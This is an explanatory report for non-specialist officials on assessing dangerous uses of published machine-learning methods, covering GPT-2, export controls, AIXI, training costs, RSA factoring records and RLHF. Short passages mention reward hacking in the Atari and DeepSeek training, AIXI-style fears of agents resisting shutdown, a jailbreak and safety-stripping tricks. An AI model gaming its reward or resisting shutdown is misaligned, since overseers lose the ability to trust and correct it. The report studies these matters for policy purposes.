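# How non-specialist officials assess dangerous uses of published machine-learning research

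## What does an official have to decide about a published method?

In machine learning, programs improve at a task by using data or experience instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. A learning method is the procedure they use to improve. Researchers publish new methods every week, mostly in the open, and most are harmless. A few could also help someone build a system that breaks into computers or deceives people on a large scale, so governments sometimes ask an official to judge a paper. That official may be an export-licensing officer or a grant manager with no training in the field. Here, a non-specialist reviewer is someone who must judge a paper but cannot check its mathematics or rerun its experiments.

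### What a paper hands to its readers

A typical conference paper is about eight pages long. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes the usual project behind one. The researchers train a model (a program whose behaviour depends on numbers it has learned) using familiar techniques with some change. They run it on standard tests, compare it with similar models and write up the result. Other researchers then review the paper, mainly to judge whether the method works as well as its inventors claim, though some conferences now also ask for an ethics statement.

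A research project may produce more than a paper. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, shows how much the other outputs matter. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text. The idea behind GPT-2 was that a model trained this way on enough varied writing would also learn other tasks, such as summarising and translating, without being trained for them specifically. Someone who has only this idea knows what to try, but little else.

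The algorithm is the idea worked out as a procedure exact enough to program. The GPT-2 paper describes it briefly, because OpenAI's researchers kept most of their previous model's design and changed a few details, such as where the network rescales its intermediate results. A good programmer can rebuild software from such a description but must guess some settings the paper leaves out. The code removes this guesswork. Shevlane writes that researchers think of code much as a biologist thinks of a lab notebook, and they share it so that others can repeat the experiment. The data is what the program learned from. For GPT-2, this was the text of about eight million web pages, which OpenAI described but did not release.

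The last item is the model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains in a footnote that the weights and the model's design together are the entire working model. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip the training, which is usually the expensive part.

OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper and the weights of a small version at once, but held back the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, until November 2019 because its staff worried about uses such as mass-produced fake news. Shevlane recounts how an undergraduate set out to reproduce the full model from the paper and how others, in an account that also mentions free computing time, eventually replicated it. The paper was enough for people with skill, patience and hardware, while the weights would have let a person of ordinary programming ability run the model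 the same day. An official who hears that a laboratory "released" something dangerous needs to find out whether it released the paper, the weights or both.

Shevlane complains more broadly that published research outputs all have "a kind of 'diplomatic immunity'". Scientists treat a trained model as knowledge to share and check, even when it is also a tool that strangers can use.

### Dual use, and three separate judgements

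Officials usually know this problem as dual use. Broadly, something is dual-use if people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends, but narrower definitions differ. The European Union's covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of the problem in language technology, defines dual use as the malicious reuse of research that its makers developed without harmful intent. A text generator that helps fraudsters but has no military application is dual-use by the study's definition and arguably not by the European one. The study's definition also excludes accidental harms, such as a translation program getting women's job titles wrong, and tools whose main purpose is harmful.

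In the broad sense, nearly every general learning method is dual-use, so the label does little to help an official decide what to do about one. *Thorny Roses* reports a 2022 survey of people working in language technology, mostly academics in Europe and North America, who rated how vulnerable their own work was to misuse on a scale from 1 to 5. Finished applications of language technology averaged 4.3, and machine-learning methods for language averaged 3.2. Within every area, the harms that people named varied widely from task to task. These opinions predate the current generation of models, but they fit the GPT-2 case in suggesting that harm is easier to see in a particular use than in a method.

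Officials tend to confuse three judgements about a method. One is how powerful it is, meaning how much better it does than earlier methods, and a paper usually contains evidence on that. For example, GPT-2 beat the best earlier results on seven of eight standard collections of text, without any training on those collections.

Whether a method is dangerous depends on its marginal contribution, meaning how much more a harmful actor could do with it than with what is already available. Judging this requires knowledge of people as well as machines. When OpenAI worried about fake news, it assumed that propagandists were short of cheap, fluent text, and no test score could show whether they were. A method's danger also need not match its technical power. A big advance at the game of Go hurts nobody directly, while a crude and technically dull trick for stripping the safety training out of a chatbot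 may be quite harmful.

An official also has to decide whether restricting the method would do any good. That depends on who else has it, how soon others would find it independently, and what honest users would lose. *Thorny Roses* cites Marchant and Pope's reasons why bans on research tend to fail: countries rarely agree on them, nobody can predict well which advances will have harmful uses, and interested parties can manipulate the law for their own ends. An official can reasonably conclude that restricting a method would achieve nothing, even if the method is powerful and dangerous.

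### Which officials face the question

Export-licensing officers have the strongest powers. In the United States they work at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides whether a company may send controlled goods, software or technology abroad. Its rules largely exempt what is already public. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national within the country can also count as an export. The bureau can notify a single company by private letter that a particular item now needs a licence.

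On June 12, 2026, Commerce sent such a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and barred foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had to disable both models because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, according to a letter from senators that August (U.S. Senate, 2026). The stated reason for the ban was an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow finding about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The legal basis is doubtful because, according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, letting someone type questions into a model probably does not release a technology, though handing over its weights probably does.

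Grant officials can refuse to fund a project or attach conditions to the money, but they decide before the method exists, when they have the least to judge. The European Union puts every project it funds through an ethics review. American law requires review boards for research on human subjects, but that is a separate concern from dangerous use, and a paper about a better training procedure may involve no human subjects. Neither review covers companies that fund their own research. Research-security staff at funding agencies and universities look mainly at people and partners, checking for problems such as undisclosed foreign funding. They may block a collaboration without forming any view of the method.

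Intelligence agencies can classify the government's own work, warn the public and make requests of companies, but they have no general power to stop a private researcher from publishing. The most relevant agency here is the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Its deputy director said in August that it wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). President Trump had already given the agency a formal role in judging them.

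### The American framework for "covered frontier models"

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. In it he told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and under a clause near the end, it cannot be read as a licensing requirement.

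The order does not define the central term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to Congress in July. Officials settled the details with the large AI companies in August but declined to publish them, so what is known comes from people close to the talks. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either phrase (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The text was still secret in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

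Critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites OpenAI, which in June limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, two weeks after the Commerce letter to Anthropic. The Center opposes the administration politically, but OpenAI itself announced the request. The Center only infers that OpenAI complied because it feared similar treatment.

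Mingyan Liu raises a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside has both the standing and the expertise to catch a mistake. The order's wording leaves some doubt about this, because the director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, which could mean setting the threshold, judging each model, or both. Liu reads it as both. Even on a narrower reading, the tests stay classified, so a developer who thinks a verdict is wrong may have little basis for challenging it.

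Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, in response to the argument that the NSA has to do the checking because no other federal agency has the staff for it. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on the developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu considers the extra time and resources manageable, and a second opinion seems worth them.

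The framework has a more basic limit for an official assessing a paper, because it judges models and a paper offers only a method. The order mentions models "under development", but officials reportedly told companies to submit them as close to launch-ready as possible, and the tests can only be run on a working system. Two laboratories could apply the same method with different amounts of data and computing power and produce models on opposite sides of the threshold. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) confirms that the framework also leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These are the models most like published papers, because nobody can recall them after release.

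Officials have also been judging research, though less formally. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported in December that at least three leading companies had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the NSA has disputed such reports.

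Whatever officials asked for, the case involved all three judgements. The mathematics was evidently powerful. The danger depended on how much computing power an attacker would need. As for restriction, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some current encryption, which suggests that a pause at one company would not have held back such findings for long.

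### Three questions for a reviewer

A non-specialist reviewer can ask three questions about a paper. Can the method be run on a real computer, and at what cost? If its inventors showed it only on games or images, does it also work on language, which today's most capable general systems use to take instructions and write software? And could it become a working part of a harmful system? These questions are drawn from proposals and practice, not from an official checklist. They most closely resemble a set of criteria in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), which borrows from older work on dual-use technology and includes the size of the possible harm, how soon it could come, how easily people can get the knowledge and how much skill they need. *Why a research ban?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more drastic proposal, to outlaw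 the publication of clever new AI algorithms. Such a law would require some test of this kind, because somebody would have to decide which algorithms count.

The questions are useful only if the reviewer can answer them from the paper's text, a phone call to an expert or a public search, partly because officials have little time. In *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder who has spent years talking to senior policymakers, imagines one who must deal with a war, a trade crisis and a stack of classified briefings before turning to AI. When the policymaker finds an hour to consult experts, one dismisses the technology as hype, another calls it important but warns against regulating it, and a third expects it to kill everyone.

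An official who asks around about whether a method is dangerous will hear those same disagreements. People who disagree about catastrophic risk can still give much the same answers to narrower questions, such as how many chips the training took, whether a university could afford them, and whether the researchers tested the method on text. Often the paper already contains the answers. A search can show whether code or weights are online and whether anyone has repeated the work. In the summer of 2019, it would have found people rebuilding GPT-2. A busy office will get some answers wrong, but a colleague or the researchers whose paper is at stake can look up the same facts and object, which a developer cannot do with a classified test.

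## Can the method be run on a real computer, and at what cost?

A method that no computer can run does not directly help someone build a harmful system, so a reviewer can start with this question. A method is uncomputable if no program could carry it out exactly, however much time it had. It is intractable if a program could carry it out in principle but would be too slow or costly at any useful size. It is affordable if the people a reviewer worries about could pay to run it. Uncomputability is permanent because it is a mathematical fact about the exact method, but an intractable method can become affordable as chips get cheaper or software improves.

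### AIXI, an agent that nobody can build exactly

The best-known uncomputable method in AI is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out in full in a 2005 book. It is a design for an ideal agent, a program that chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible in surroundings it does not know at first. Officials may well see the name in discussions of AI's dangers. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) mentions AIXI as one of the frameworks that encouraged researchers to picture advanced AI as a goal-seeker that might resist shutdown or gather resources, because both help with almost any goal.

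*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009), which Hutter co-wrote, gives AIXI's rule in one line of mathematics. At each step the agent has a record of its past actions and of the observations and rewards that followed. It considers every computer program that would have produced exactly that record, and treats each one as a theory of its surroundings. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. A 10-bit program, for example, counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The agent then works out what each program predicts for every course of action over a fixed number of future steps, averages the predicted rewards by weight, and takes the action with the highest average.

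No computer can do this exactly. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and some of them never finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so a computer following AIXI's rule would have no reliable way to determine which programs to abandon. It could keep improving its estimates of the probabilities but could never establish that they were final. *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) calls the probabilities "only limit-computable", which means roughly this. The same paper quotes Hutter describing AIXI as computationally intractable, which is a weaker claim. Experts use the two terms loosely, so an official who hears either one should ask which is meant.

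Hutter also designed a time-bounded version, AIXI*tl*. It considers only programs up to a certain length, lets each run for a limited time per move, and picks the output with the best provable guarantee of future reward. A computer could do this in principle, but it would take far too long. There are more than 10^30 possible programs of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen characters of text. A chip that did 990 trillion operations a second and spent only one on each program would need about 40 million years to choose a single move.

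Veness and colleagues got a program running by replacing both halves of the rule with approximations that need less computation. For prediction, they replaced the set of all programs with models that guess the next bit of experience from the most recent ones, going back at most 96 bits. For planning, they sampled possible futures (the "Monte Carlo" part) instead of examining them all. In one test, on a four-by-four grid, the agent has four moves and can receive two different rewards, so looking 12 steps ahead in full would mean following 8^12 branches, about 69 billion. The agent played almost perfectly with 500 samples and 0.3 seconds per move.

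The experiments ran on a workstation of the time, with two four-core processors and 24 gigabytes of memory. The agent learned tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, a poker game with three cards, and several mazes. In these games its slowest moves took about 13 seconds. In a version of Pac-Man that hid most of the maze from it, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, although it never learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. The researchers put their code online.

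AIXI is uncomputable, but a reviewer who cleared it for that reason in 2005 would have missed that people could build an approximation. The approximation posed little danger. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extends the prediction half so that programmers can build in background knowledge more easily. When a paper describes an uncomputable ideal, the useful question is whether anyone has run an approximation and what it managed to do.

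### Rice's theorem

Officials may also hear that mathematics makes it impossible to vet software at all. People who say this usually cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no single procedure can examine every possible program and always answer correctly whether it has a given property. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack.

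The proof builds on Turing's. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "attack". We could then take any program, suppress its output, and add a last line that prints "attack". The new program would print the word exactly when the original program stops, so the checker would reveal which programs stop. Turing proved that no checker can do that for all programs.

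So no scanner can catch every harmful program while passing every harmless one, and an official can safely distrust a vendor who promises this. The theorem is much less of an obstacle to studying one program at a time. Veness and colleagues, for example, worked out that the time their agent needs for each move does not grow as it keeps playing. A checker can also be useful if it is allowed to answer "don't know" or make some mistakes. The theorem does not apply to facts about the code itself, such as how many weights a model has or whether a program contains instructions for using a network.

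Testing a trained language model on every input up to a given length is computable but intractable. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and producing each token takes a fixed amount of arithmetic that always finishes. A tester could therefore try every such input in principle. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs that are 1,000 tokens long, which is far too many to check. Testers have to choose samples, so they can miss problems.

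### Estimating the cost of a training run

For most papers that an official is likely to see, computability is not in doubt, because the researchers have already run the method. The question is what it would cost someone else. If the method involves training a language model, a rule of thumb gives a rough answer:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Here, a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and parameters are the model's weights. For each token of training text, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction: one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, which gives the factor of six.

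Suppose a paper describes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 240 billion tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or about 10^22 operations (FLOP) in total. An H100, a chip that many companies use for training, can do up to 990 trillion operations a second in the number format most common for this work. In practice it sits idle much of the time while data is moved, so 40% of the maximum is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, the run would take about 7,000 hours on one chip. The work can be split efficiently across many chips, and 100 of them would finish in about three days.

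Chip rental prices change with supply, so a reviewer should look up the current price. At $3 an hour, a fairly typical rate in 2025, the run costs about $21,000. Each additional dollar per hour adds about $7,000.

| Job | FLOP | Hours on one H100 | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain an existing 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 4 × 10^17 | 0.3 | about $1 |
| Train the same model from scratch on 240 billion tokens | 10^22 | 7,000 | about $21,000 |
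| Repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 2.8 million | about $8.4 million |

The figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, is an estimate from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a treaty to limit the FLOP used in training runs. For their own cost estimates, Scher and colleagues assumed a newer chip, a coarser number format and 50% use of the chip's capacity. Such choices can change the answer severalfold, but this seldom matters at this stage because a reviewer mostly needs to know whether a method costs as much as a car or an office building.

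The table also shows that the cost depends on the kind of training a paper describes. Many methods only adjust an existing model. If that model's weights are public, a harmful actor pays only for the adjustment and for running the result. Running a model of this size takes about 14 billion operations per token, and an ordinary gaming computer can process many tokens a second.

The formula covers only one successful run, leaving out failed attempts, salaries and the cost of collecting data. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction should be counted. The formula also underestimates the computation needed for methods that train a model on many of its own attempts at a problem, since producing the attempts takes computation too. Companies often keep the number of parameters or tokens secret, so only outside estimates of these figures are available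 for many leading models.

### 3SUM and RSA

Assessing a paper about a faster algorithm takes a different kind of arithmetic, because computer scientists usually describe an algorithm's speed by how its running time grows with the size of the input. A standard example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes time proportional to n², where n is the length of the list, so doubling the list quadruples the time. For decades nobody lowered the exponent, and many researchers came to assume that nobody could. They used this assumption to argue that dozens of other problems must be hard too.

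*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) proved them wrong by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. This was a major event for theorists because the same algorithm speeds up a family of problems that researchers had already linked to 3SUM.

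On a list of a billion numbers, the method reduces the number of steps by a factor of n^0.0008, or about 1.017, a saving of less than 2%. Halving the time would require a list of about 10^376 numbers, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Even the 2% saving is theoretical, because the exponent leaves out fixed multipliers, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as "enormous". They call the algorithms "potentially impractical in their current form", but expect that others can improve the exponents.

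The record for breaking RSA keys changed in almost the opposite way. RSA is a widely used encryption scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring, which here means recovering the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to make a public number. Its inventors' company published a list of such public numbers as a challenge. From 2020 until this September, the largest that anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits long. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), the job took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines around the world, where a core-year is one processor core working for a year.

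On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced the factors of an 862-bit number, and *New RSA number factored* reported the announcement the same day. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help and posted both primes on his website (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*).

Neither Lu nor Weis used a new algorithm. According to Lu's account, which kjfriedo summarises in Slovak in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, he used the established method and a free program that researchers had used for years. Cognition's AI agent, Devin, helped him move the slowest parts onto GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. The computation took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000. Most of that went on sieving, a stage Lu estimates he made about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known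 effort. Weis also had Claude adapt existing software for GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that his run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that the GPUs would otherwise have been idle.

An official who asked an expert in August would probably have heard that factoring the 862-bit number was feasible but expensive. Thomé, who was on the team that set the 2020 record, told Scientific American in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he expected it to take about three times as much computation as the 829-bit number. That estimate may be correct for the old software, but anyone who budgeted from it would have considerably overestimated Lu's bill.

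The *Scientific American* article also shows that a correct answer reveals little about how someone got it. Anyone can confirm Lu's result by division. But the article, published before Lu had explained his work, reported that he seemingly had not used AI and that he claimed to have needed only "good old paper and pencil". His technical description, which included the agents and the GPUs, came out six days after the factors.

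None of this threatens the keys in normal use today, which are at least 2,048 bits long. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an unsigned monitoring site, extrapolates that factoring a 2,048-bit key by the same method would be about 35 billion times harder than the September record. Older 1,024-bit keys are much weaker. Researchers in San Diego and Nancy found a way to forge signatures from such a key without factoring it. This took them 1,380 core-years, compared with estimates of 500,000 to a million for factoring (McKay, 2026, *New Technique Bypasses 1,024-Bit RSA Without Factoring It*). In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, further reduced the resources needed to attack these keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

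An official cannot judge a result's practical effect by how much it excites specialists. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'*, gives one cryptographer's verdict on a result from late November. In the same article, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT says the result will not threaten today's encryption, and they can both be right. To find out what a result changes in practice, the reviewer has to compare the resources an attack needed before it with those needed now.

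### Why "too expensive" needs a date

Cryptographers already expect such estimates to go out of date. Nadia Heninger, another member of the 2020 team, told SciTechDaily that researchers need to keep setting factoring records so that their advice on key lengths stays current.

Training AI gets cheaper because chips improve, and because better algorithms and data mean that a given amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues call this increase rapid and cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who compared language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The study measured how well models predict text, which is only a proxy for what they can do, and its data are three years old. Because the estimate averages over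 many inventions, any particular method may not get cheaper at that rate.

A reviewer can still use this estimate to record when to reassess a method. Suppose that reproducing a method costs $10 million today and the reviewer is worried about groups that could spend $100,000. The cost has to fall a hundredfold, which is between six and seven halvings. If the cost halves every eight months, that takes about four and a half years. It takes less than three years if each halving takes five months, and almost eight if each takes fourteen. Cheaper chips would shorten all of these times. A sensible entry is therefore something like "too expensive for small groups, look again in two years". Lu's tenfold saving on sieving is a reason to look sooner if somebody announces a much faster version.

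### Where to find the answer in a paper

A reviewer can look for several things without following the mathematics:

- The hardware. Papers that report experiments often name the chips and how many the researchers used, usually in a section on the experimental setup or in an appendix.
- The running time, together with the size of the task. Veness and colleagues give seconds per move for each game, which is enough to tell that anyone with a good desktop computer could have repeated the work.
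- The number of parameters and training tokens, for a language model. The formula turns these into a cost even if the researchers give none.
- Released code or weights, which the paper may link to, and any faster version that somebody else has posted.
- The researchers' own remarks about limits. Searching the text for words such as "impractical", "constant" and "limitations" takes a minute, and in the 3SUM paper it leads straight to the sentence that matters.

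Missing numbers can also be informative. The outline of the 3SUM paper lists algorithms and proofs but no experiments, so a reviewer can tell that its results are theoretical without understanding them. The review should not stop there, since AIXI also began as pure theory.

Officials need an expert to judge what would happen if someone changed the method or ran it at a larger size. A non-specialist can read that the AIXI approximation would fail on real images but cannot tell whether a better prediction model would fix that, or whether a slow program is inherently slow or has never had a good engineer working on it. An official can raise both points in a short phone call. Asking "What would it take to make this ten times cheaper to run, and is anyone trying?" is better than asking whether the method is practical, because an expert could truthfully have called factoring an 862-bit number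 impractical for most organisations until a few weeks before Lu did it.

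## Does a method shown on games or images also work on language?

Researchers often test new learning methods on games or images, because games are scored automatically and standard image collections come with the right answers. A reviewer who sees only those experiments has to guess whether the method will transfer, meaning work on a different kind of task. Language is the most useful case to ask about because so many other tasks can be done through it. The same language model can answer questions, write software, follow instructions and operate other programs by writing commands for them. A better method for training language models may therefore improve all of these abilities together, unlike a better method for playing Go, which may improve only Go.

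When OpenAI trained GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to follow instructions, the effects spread to tasks that were rare in the training data. The training requests were mostly in English, with very few about code or in other languages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trained model could still summarise code and answer questions about it, and that it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Without this training, GPT-3 could also do these things, but only with more careful prompting.

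### From simulated robots to chatbots

The method behind that result came from games and robotics. It is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts itself to get more of them. Normally a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward, which is easy for a game with a score but hard for a task like cleaning a table.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the rule with human judgement. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip showed the better behaviour. A second program, the reward model, learned to score clips in a way that predicted these choices. If it gives two clips total scores of A and B, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

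e^A / (e^A + e^B)

If two clips have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the first clip scores one point higher, the predicted chance is about 73%. The agent was then trained in the simulator to earn high scores from the reward model. People kept comparing new clips during this training, which stopped the agent from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. They judged less than 1% of what the agent did. With about an hour of their time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a hand-written reward.

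The next step, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), also used Atari games and added demonstrations by experts. In seven of nine games, its agent beat one that only imitated the experts. The paper also reported reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers did not intend.

The method moved to text in 2019, when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to a mid-sized version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They no longer needed a simulator, since a language model can produce text for people to judge without one. But they needed a model that could already write, because an untrained one would hardly ever produce a readable sentence. They also changed the question, asking people to pick the best of four texts to make better use of the time each person spent reading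 the prompt.

They also added a penalty for differing too much from the original GPT-2. A reward model learns from a limited set of examples, and strange text unlike those examples may get a high score by accident. The penalty grows as the new model favours text that the original would rarely produce, which keeps the output coherent.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a language model learned from 5,000 comparisons by human labellers to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People preferred its versions to the original model's about 86% of the time. Summarising went less well, and after 60,000 comparisons the models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. OpenAI explains that it had asked the labellers only to ensure accuracy, and they preferred copied sentences. On summaries of Reddit posts, the labellers agreed with the researchers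 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The remedy was largely better management of the labellers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, as often as the researchers agreed with one another. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 46%, because the labellers were choosing between two summaries and guessing would give 50%. The team also used larger models and collected about 65,000 comparisons in big batches. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to Reddit users' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on examples. Models trained on Reddit posts also summarised news articles well,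 with no training on news.

Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from one task to nearly anything that OpenAI's customers asked for. Forty contractors wrote example answers to some requests and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 others. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues note that the method was "originally developed for training simple robots" and for Atari games. Later that year OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, which it had trained in the same way with conversations added. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which he updated last month, Lambert (2025) calls the method a crucial tool for building the latest systems.

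The central procedure barely changed in those five years. Each time, researchers fitted a reward model to human choices and trained another model to score well on it. A reviewer reading the 2017 paper could have noticed that the procedure requires only results that people can compare, and that people can compare texts. But the reviewer could not have learned from the paper when a language model good enough to start from would appear, or that managing the labellers would be so much of the work.

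### Checkable answers

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said one weakness of this training was that there was "no source of truth". Labellers reward answers that look right to them, and some of those are wrong. Games do not have this problem because the rules determine who won. For language, the nearest equivalents are mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests the software must pass.

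The company DeepSeek used such problems to train R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a simple program checked them. Training scores each answer relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Each wrong answer counts for less because there are more of them. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the right answers more likely.

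On a 2024 American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average for human competitors. This stage of training used no worked solutions. The model learned to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches because doing so earned more reward.

The same approach did not extend to all writing, since no program can check whether an essay is good. For general requests, DeepSeek returned to reward models trained on preferences, although another language model supplied many of those preferences. It used these reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use led to reward hacking. Model size also mattered, as early trials with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gains in mathematics, and only models of 32 billion or more improved clearly.

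### Why tree search was harder to move

DeepSeek also tried to use tree search, the technique that made AlphaGo and its successors strong at board games. A program using tree search considers possible moves, then the replies to each, and spends most of its time on the branches that look best. It judges the branches with a value model, which estimates who is likely to win from an unfinished game. In the later versions, the search finds better moves than the program would choose without searching, the program learns to imitate them, and the improved program makes the next search stronger.

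Guo and colleagues could not get this cycle to work on text, partly because there are so many possible texts. A Go board has 361 points, so there are fewer than 10^512 ways to play 200 moves. By the count in the previous section, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The team limited how far the search could extend from each step, but the model could then get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall.

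Size cannot be the whole explanation, because no computer can search all of Go either. A program can ignore most of the tree if its value model is reliable, and in Go the value model learns from huge numbers of finished games with a definite winner. In mathematics, a checker can mark the final answer, but judging whether a half-written solution is going well is much harder, and the team found it difficult to train a value model to do this. They had related trouble when they tried to reward individual steps of reasoning, because it is unclear what counts as one step and hard to check automatically whether a step is correct.

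They warned that these failures did not show the approach could not work, and later research partly supports them. *DeepSearch* (2025) built tree search into training by letting each branch add as many as 256 tokens at a time, which limits a solution to about 64 steps instead of more than 16,000. The length was a compromise, because longer pieces made the tree narrower and the search less likely to find a correct solution. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) tested a search in the style of AlphaZero, one of AlphaGo's successors, on school arithmetic and number puzzles. Accuracy fell when the search went beyond a moderate amount. The cause was the rule for choosing which branch to follow, and a different rule fixed the problem without any change to the model.

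*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, an August survey of the field (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found researchers using tree search both to answer questions and to produce training data. In mathematics and programming, studies routinely report gains of 10–40% over having the model write a single answer. The survey also lists several projects from 2023 to 2025 that repeated a cycle of searching and training, so other groups were getting results from a method that DeepSeek could not scale up. It recommends tree search mainly where a program can reliably check the final answer, and warns that the search is fragile when the scoring is noisy.

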